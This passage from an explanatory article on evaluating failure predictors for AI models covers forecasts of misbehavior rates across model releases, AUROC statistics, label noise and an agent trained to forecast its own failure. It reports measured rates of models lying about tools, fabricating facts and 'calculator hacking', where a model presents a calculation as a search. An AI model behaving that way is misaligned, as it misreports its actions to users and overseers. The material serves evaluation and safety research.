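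Both figures are accurate, but the 92 percent comes from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right. The cases were drawn from nine kinds of prohibited content and include only those where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. In three of its six misses, it found no violations in either model and so didn't predict a direction of change. Always predicting an increase would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases.

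Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the usual test 9 times. A developer who sees a forecast increase can't assume the 92 percent accuracy that the simulation had on larger changes, because nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. It is still reasonable to care less about small changes, since their direction may be mostly noise.

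Thirteen cases are also too few to show that the simulation predicts better than a simple rule. In the second and third releases, a rule predicting that each behavior would reverse its previous change would have been right about 7 of the 8 large changes, as many as the simulation. Such rules are easy to find after the fact, and this one may well fail next time.

The median error factor also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is to assume that the rates won't change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues publish rates for 20 behaviors of GPT-5.4, which can be compared directly with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

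| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Median error factor | Largest error factor | Correlation with real rates (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1.5 | 21 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2's rates, unchanged | 1.5 | 5 | 0.87 |

By these measures, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. The correlations are high mainly because some behaviors are always far more common than others. The median also doesn't show the worst error, which was for "calculator hacking". This is when the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

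The simulation was more useful where rates changed. For 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its error was smaller than that of the no-change baseline. Its best forecast was for lying about tools, where it predicted 198 cases per 100,000 replies and the rate rose from 65 to 207. A forecast of 66 would also have been correct on direction, while the no-change baseline cannot predict an increase at all.

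Williams and colleagues chose log loss in advance for their formal tests. The simulation had a lower log loss than the no-change baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average log loss was slightly higher. Its average would have been lower than the baseline's without one behavior, fabricated facts, for which it forecast 127 cases per 100,000 when the previous rate was 268 and the real rate was 322. Log loss gives common behaviors most of the weight, because being wrong by the same factor adds a hundred times less to the loss when a behavior is a hundred times rarer. This makes it poorly suited to safety, where the rarest behaviors may be the most harmful.

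Error factors measure ratios, so a rise from 1 to 2 cases counts as much as one from 100 to 200. They can also reward a developer for ignoring an unlikely jump. Suppose a rate has a 90 percent chance of being 1 per 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of being 100 per 100,000. Forecasting 1 gives the best median error factor, whereas forecasting the expected rate, 10.9, gives the best expected log loss. Error factors also treat underestimates and overestimates alike, although underestimates are usually worse when the behavior is dangerous.

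OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, it replaced them with results from an improved simulation. Replacing them before seeing the rates protects against choosing forecasts to fit the outcome, but the first set is a better guide to what the company could have known when it decided to release the model. On log loss, the first set did not significantly beat either baseline.

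Forecasts of rates also have a randomness floor. If a behavior appears in 10 of 200,000 sampled replies, chance alone will typically move the count by about 3 in either direction. Real rates also drifted while a model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, so a forecast that is right for the first week may be wrong for the third. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would probably produce a forecast near zero, and the error would barely affect the log loss.

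## Designing a test that can tell two predictors apart

Rare failures also make it hard to compare predictors of individual cases. If a subject model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, a predictor's AUROC depends on where it ranked the ten failures. Two or three lucky rankings can put the worse predictor ahead.

### Why the number of failures matters most

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the error due to chance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give an approximation for an AUROC of A measured on n₁ successes and n₀ failures:

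SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random successes both outrank a random failure, approximately A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random success outranks two random failures, approximately 2A²/(1 + A). For B's AUROC of 0.856 on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.015 with 100 failures and 0.040 with 10. Adding 9,000 successes to the test with 10 failures lowers the standard error only to 0.039.

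These figures are rough because the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that forecasts follow a particular smooth distribution. Exchanging the roles of success and failure gives 0.024 and 0.076 instead. B has only two forecast values, so its standard error can be calculated directly from the shares of successes and failures that got the higher one. It is 0.019 with 100 failures and 0.058 with 10. With 10 failures, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, which covers both mediocre and excellent predictors.

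*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a simulation based on health records in which 0.92 percent of cases involved a suicide attempt. The reliability of AUROC depended on the number of attempts, not on how rare they were. With 1,000 attempts, AUROC had almost no bias. A subject model that fails 1 percent of the time would need to be asked 100,000 questions to produce that many failures.

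Comparing two predictors takes more data than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a comparison that tests the predictors on separate cases needs 176 successes and 176 failures per predictor for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90. At a 1 percent failure rate, collecting 176 failures takes about 17,600 questions per predictor.

### Choosing more hard cases

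An evaluator can get more failures by including a larger share of hard questions. Suppose the evaluator can afford only 400 runs of the subject model, and uses all 200 hard questions from the worked example and 200 of the 800 easy ones. This test should produce about 88 failures, compared with 40 in a random sample of 400.

If the subject model's results already exist, the evaluator can instead select by outcome, keeping all 100 failures and 100 randomly chosen successes. This saves money when the predictor, for example a person, is the main expense. Selecting by outcome distorts different scores than the other method does.

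| Expected result | All 1,000 questions | 200 easy, 200 hard | 100 successes, 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 90% | 78% | 50% |
| B's Brier score | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.230 |
| B's log loss, nats | 0.214 | 0.389 | 0.721 |
| B's ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.286 |
| B's AUROC | 0.856 | 0.791 | 0.856 |
| Accuracy after rejecting hard questions | 98% | 98% | 84% |

As before, changing the mix of easy and hard questions leaves B calibrated but lowers its AUROC, while selecting by outcome does the reverse.

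The evaluator can correct both distortions by weighting each case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. An easy question chosen with probability 1/4 then counts four times, and a hard one that was certain to be chosen counts once. The Brier score, log loss and calibration are computed with weighted averages. For AUROC, each pair of a success and a failure counts in proportion to the product of their weights. This works only if the evaluator knows the selection probabilities and every case had some chance of selection.

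*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a model of breast cancer risk, using the women who developed the disease and a sample of those who did not. Without weights, there seemed to be 18.4 times as many cancers as the model predicted. With weights, the ratio was 1.68, close to the 1.69 in the full population. The unweighted ranking score was also too low, at 0.61 instead of 0.65, because people with longer follow-up were more likely to enter the sample.

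The correction matters even more when the outcome is very rare. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could spot money laundering. They kept all 1,251 illegal transactions from a set of about a million and sampled 2,502 legal ones, including those other classifiers had found most suspicious. A rule that flags everything is right 33.3 percent of the time on this sample but only 0.123 percent on the full set. After weighting, flags from the seven language models were right 0.94 to 1.03 times as often as flags from this rule, so the models had almost no ability to pick out illegal transactions.

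Including a larger share of hard questions can make a test more precise for one score and less precise for another. The difference in Brier score between A and B has a standard error of 0.0046 on the 400 chosen questions, compared with 0.0047 on all 1,000 and 0.0074 on a random sample of 400. But for B's AUROC, the chosen questions are slightly worse than random ones, with a standard error of 0.035 compared with 0.030. The AUROC depends heavily on failures among the easy questions, and the chosen sample contains only about four such failures, each counted four times.

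Oversampling failures in the training data causes a similar loss of calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) found that oversampling hardly changed the AUROC of clinical risk models but raised their Brier scores by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), recalibration after training corrected the loss.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison needs separate data sets for training the predictors, recalibrating them and testing them. All attempts at a given task, and all versions of a given question, belong in the same set. Otherwise a predictor may do well by memorizing which tasks were hard. Baselines should also come from the training data, whether a single constant or a success rate for each topic.

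Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, followed this rule by learning their recalibration on one set and applying it to another. Replacing each score with the success rate of its bin gave the lowest ECE but reduced AUROC. One likely reason is that different scores in the same bin became ties. With binned recalibration, it is sensible to also report the AUROC of the original scores.

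Both predictors should then forecast the same cases for the same subject model. The evaluator subtracts one predictor's penalty from the other's on each case and calculates the standard error from these differences:

SE = √(variance of the differences / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing language models, and it works equally well for comparing their predictors. In the worked example, A's Brier score is 0.0256 worse than B's. The standard error of that difference is 0.0047 when both predict the same cases, but 0.0090 when A and B have separate tests of 1,000 questions. Separate tests would need almost four times as many questions for the same precision. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives the corresponding correction to the standard error for two AUROCs from the same cases.

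The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but ten attempts at one task are not. Suppose the 1,000 cases were ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and all ten attempts at a task had the same forecasts and the same outcome. The test would contain only 100 independent cases. The standard error of the difference between A and B would rise from 0.0047 to 0.015, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

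Real tests can come close to this extreme. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times the usual one on mathematics questions translated into several languages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

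A simple remedy is to resample by task. The evaluator draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test, and includes all the attempts at each task drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the difference between the predictors' scores and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences form a confidence interval. This works for AUROC as well as for averages, but it can't make up for a shortage of failures in the original test, because every new sample reuses the same ones.

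Comparing many predictors also raises the risk of false positives. Twelve predictors make 66 pairs, and if all were equally good, about three pairs would still differ significantly at the 5 percent level. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest of the 66 p-values to be below 0.05/66, the next below 0.05/65, and so on until one fails.

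Running the subject model several times on each task also reduces noise. Miller calculates that if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second attempt per task removes a third of the variance in the model's average score. Extra attempts can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

Another option is to remove the randomness from the model's answers, as Cencerrado and colleagues did. Miller advises against this. It changes the behavior under test and, in the same example, triples the variance between questions. A fixed outcome is convenient for studying predictors, but a test for a deployed model should use the settings it is deployed with.

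### Knowing which tasks are easy and which attempts will fail

Even a precise comparison can measure the wrong ability. As in the example with two programming tasks, a predictor can get a high AUROC by knowing which tasks are easy, without predicting which attempts at a given task will fail. Amit and colleagues make the same distinction for long answers. Confidence may be higher for correct parts of easy answers than for wrong parts of hard ones, even if it is no lower for the wrong parts than for the correct parts within any single answer.

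Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated these abilities in an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The agent carried out household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, with up to 30 steps per attempt. At each step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. About 20 percent of attempts at the 128 test tasks did. Hathidara gave every step the outcome of its attempt and calculated AUROC in four ways:

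- Pooled AUROC compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one.
- Between-task AUROC first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so it rewards only knowledge of which tasks are easy.
- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over the tasks that had both.
- Depth-matched within-task AUROC also compares only steps with the same number, such as the fifth step of one attempt with the fifth step of another.

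A baseline ignored the agent and ranked earlier steps above later ones. These are the results before any training, over all steps.

| AUROC | Agent's confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between tasks | 0.884 | – |
| Within tasks | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Within tasks, depth-matched | 0.633 | 0.5 |

The step number scores well because failed attempts tend to last longer. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 30. Ranking their steps by number alone gives an AUROC of 0.83, because the last 20 steps all come from the failed attempt. This doesn't help someone watching an attempt in progress, because at step 5 the attempts that will succeed and those that will fail have the same step number. When Hathidara used only the first three steps, the baseline's pooled AUROC fell to 0.499, while the agent's confidence still scored 0.689 pooled,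 0.825 between tasks and 0.606 within them.

The agent's confidence was therefore a much better predictor of which tasks it would fail than of which attempts at a given task would fail. The 0.884 may overstate how well it predicted task failure, because each task's average includes confidence from late in long, failing attempts. The within-task results are uncertain because only 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

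### What training on the Brier score changed

Hathidara then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing tasks and for accurate confidence. The confidence reward was 1 minus the Brier penalty. Four versions used this reward or a reweighted form of it, each with a small bonus to keep the agent from stating the same confidence every time. A control version was rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format.

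| Result | Untrained | Format only | Four Brier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
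| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The largest improvements are in calibration, but Hathidara points out that much of that improvement came from learning the base rate. Only about 5 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so a constant forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. In the first three steps, the trained agents beat a constant forecast, but only by roughly 3 to 12 percent.

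One of the bonuses also made the reward improper by favoring confidence near 50 percent. With the weight Hathidara used, the best report was (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of the true probability p, so an agent certain to fail would score best by stating 14 percent. At the actual success rate, the formula gives an average of about 18 percent. The agent trained with this bonus and the ordinary Brier reward stated 16 percent.

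Discrimination improved mostly between tasks. At the first step, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. The agent had learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and no version significantly improved it.

The comparison must use the same tasks. One trained version had a within-task AUROC of 0.661, apparently better than the untrained agent's 0.606. But the trained version's figure came from 15 tasks and the untrained agent's from 20, with only seven in common. On those seven, training changed AUROC by −0.092 (confidence interval −0.262 to 0.062), so seven tasks are too few to tell whether training helped or hurt.

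In a second environment, the text adventure TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 after training. Hathidara could not tell from the control whether the increase came from the Brier reward or from the agent stating its confidence more consistently. In a third environment, a simulated web shop, fewer than 2 percent of attempts succeeded. Only two or three tasks had both successes and failures, so Hathidara could not estimate the effect.

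### Wrong labels

A test also depends on correct outcomes. Amit and colleagues analyzed what happens to AUROC when e of N cases have the wrong label. If the test has equal numbers of successes and failures and the errors are random, the average shift is about

(e/N) × |2A − 1|

toward 0.5. A perfect predictor therefore scores 0.90 if 10 percent of the labels are wrong, while a predictor at chance is unaffected. The better the predictor, the more it loses, so wrong labels make good predictors harder to tell apart. In the worst case the shift is 2e/N, because the errors may fall on the cases with the most extreme forecasts.

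Random errors do far more damage when failures are rare. Let α be the share of labeled failures that are really successes, and β the share of labeled successes that are really failures. The measured AUROC is then

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − α − β).

Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 labels are wrong and the true AUROC is 0.856. The measured AUROC is 0.849 with 500 real failures, 0.826 with 100, and 0.68 with only 10. In the last case, about 10 successes are mislabeled as failures, so they make up about half of the labeled failures (α ≈ 1/2).

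Even a single mislabeled success can lower the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.78, if it has the highest forecast in the test and is counted as the eleventh failure. The mislabeled cases also double the apparent failure rate, so a calibrated predictor looks overconfident.

Grading errors are more misleading if they follow the same pattern as the forecasts. If an automatic grader wrongly fails long answers, and a predictor gives low forecasts to questions that need long answers, the predictor gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes.

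When failures are rare, an evaluator can check every labeled failure by hand, along with a random sample of labeled successes. Checking only the cases where a predictor was confidently wrong would favor that predictor, because it would remove labeling errors that hurt its score and leave those that help it.

Wrong labels in the training data have a different effect. In *Weighted Brier Score*, cancer risk models trained on randomly mislabeled outcomes had nearly the same AUROC as one trained on correct outcomes, but they were poorly calibrated.

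### When the model or the questions change

Developers often train a predictor on one set of questions and use it on another, or keep it after updating the subject model. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on ten datasets and tested them on six others, using answers from six reasoning models. The best average AUROC was only 0.672, and the best ECE, from a different method, was 0.148. Measuring how much of this weakness came from the change of datasets would also require the predictors' scores on questions from the original ten that were not used in training.

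Poor results after a change can mean that the forecasts are at the wrong level, in the wrong order, or both. In PredictaBoard's test on new kinds of question, calibration worsened most. An evaluator can check which applies by fitting Platt scaling's multiplier s and constant t to the new results.

For calibrated forecasts, s is 1 and t is 0. If s is still close to 1 but t is not close to 0, the forecasts are too high or too low by a similar amount in log-odds. If s is close to 0, the forecasts no longer distinguish successes from failures, and if s is negative, higher forecasts tend to go with fewer successes. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026) tests forecasts about crypto tokens on a later group of tokens. It reports a slope and an intercept of this kind alongside AUROC, with standard errors that allow for correlation between tokens from the same day.

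Suppose an update raises the subject model's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent, and a developer keeps using B. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Correct answers after the update | AUROC | ECE | s | Brier skill after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 792 of 800 easy, 158 of 200 hard | 0.837 | 0.050 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 760 of 800 easy, 190 of 200 hard | 0.5 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the predictions are mainly wrong in their overall level, and recalibration fixes that. In the second, the questions that used to be hard no longer are, so recalibration can only turn B into a constant predictor, and the developer needs to train a replacement for B.

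AUROC may also fall because the mix of easy and hard questions has changed, rather than because the predictor is worse. To check, the evaluator can reweight the old test to match the new mix of question types. If AUROC on the reweighted test falls by the same amount, the change in the mix explains the drop.

Even if the AUROC does not fall, the meaning of a low forecast can change. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.70. A high-risk flag is right about 70 percent of the time if half of all cases have the outcome, but only about 10 percent of the time if 3 percent do. In the first row of the table above, the model still fails 42 of the 200 hard questions, compared with 84 before the update, so a reviewer who checks all 200 finds half as many errors for the same work.

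These checks need failures too. With 200 new cases and 10 failures, the standard error is about 0.015 for the subject model's accuracy but 0.06 for B's AUROC. A developer will therefore usually notice that the forecasts are too high or too low on average well before it is clear that they rank cases less reliably.
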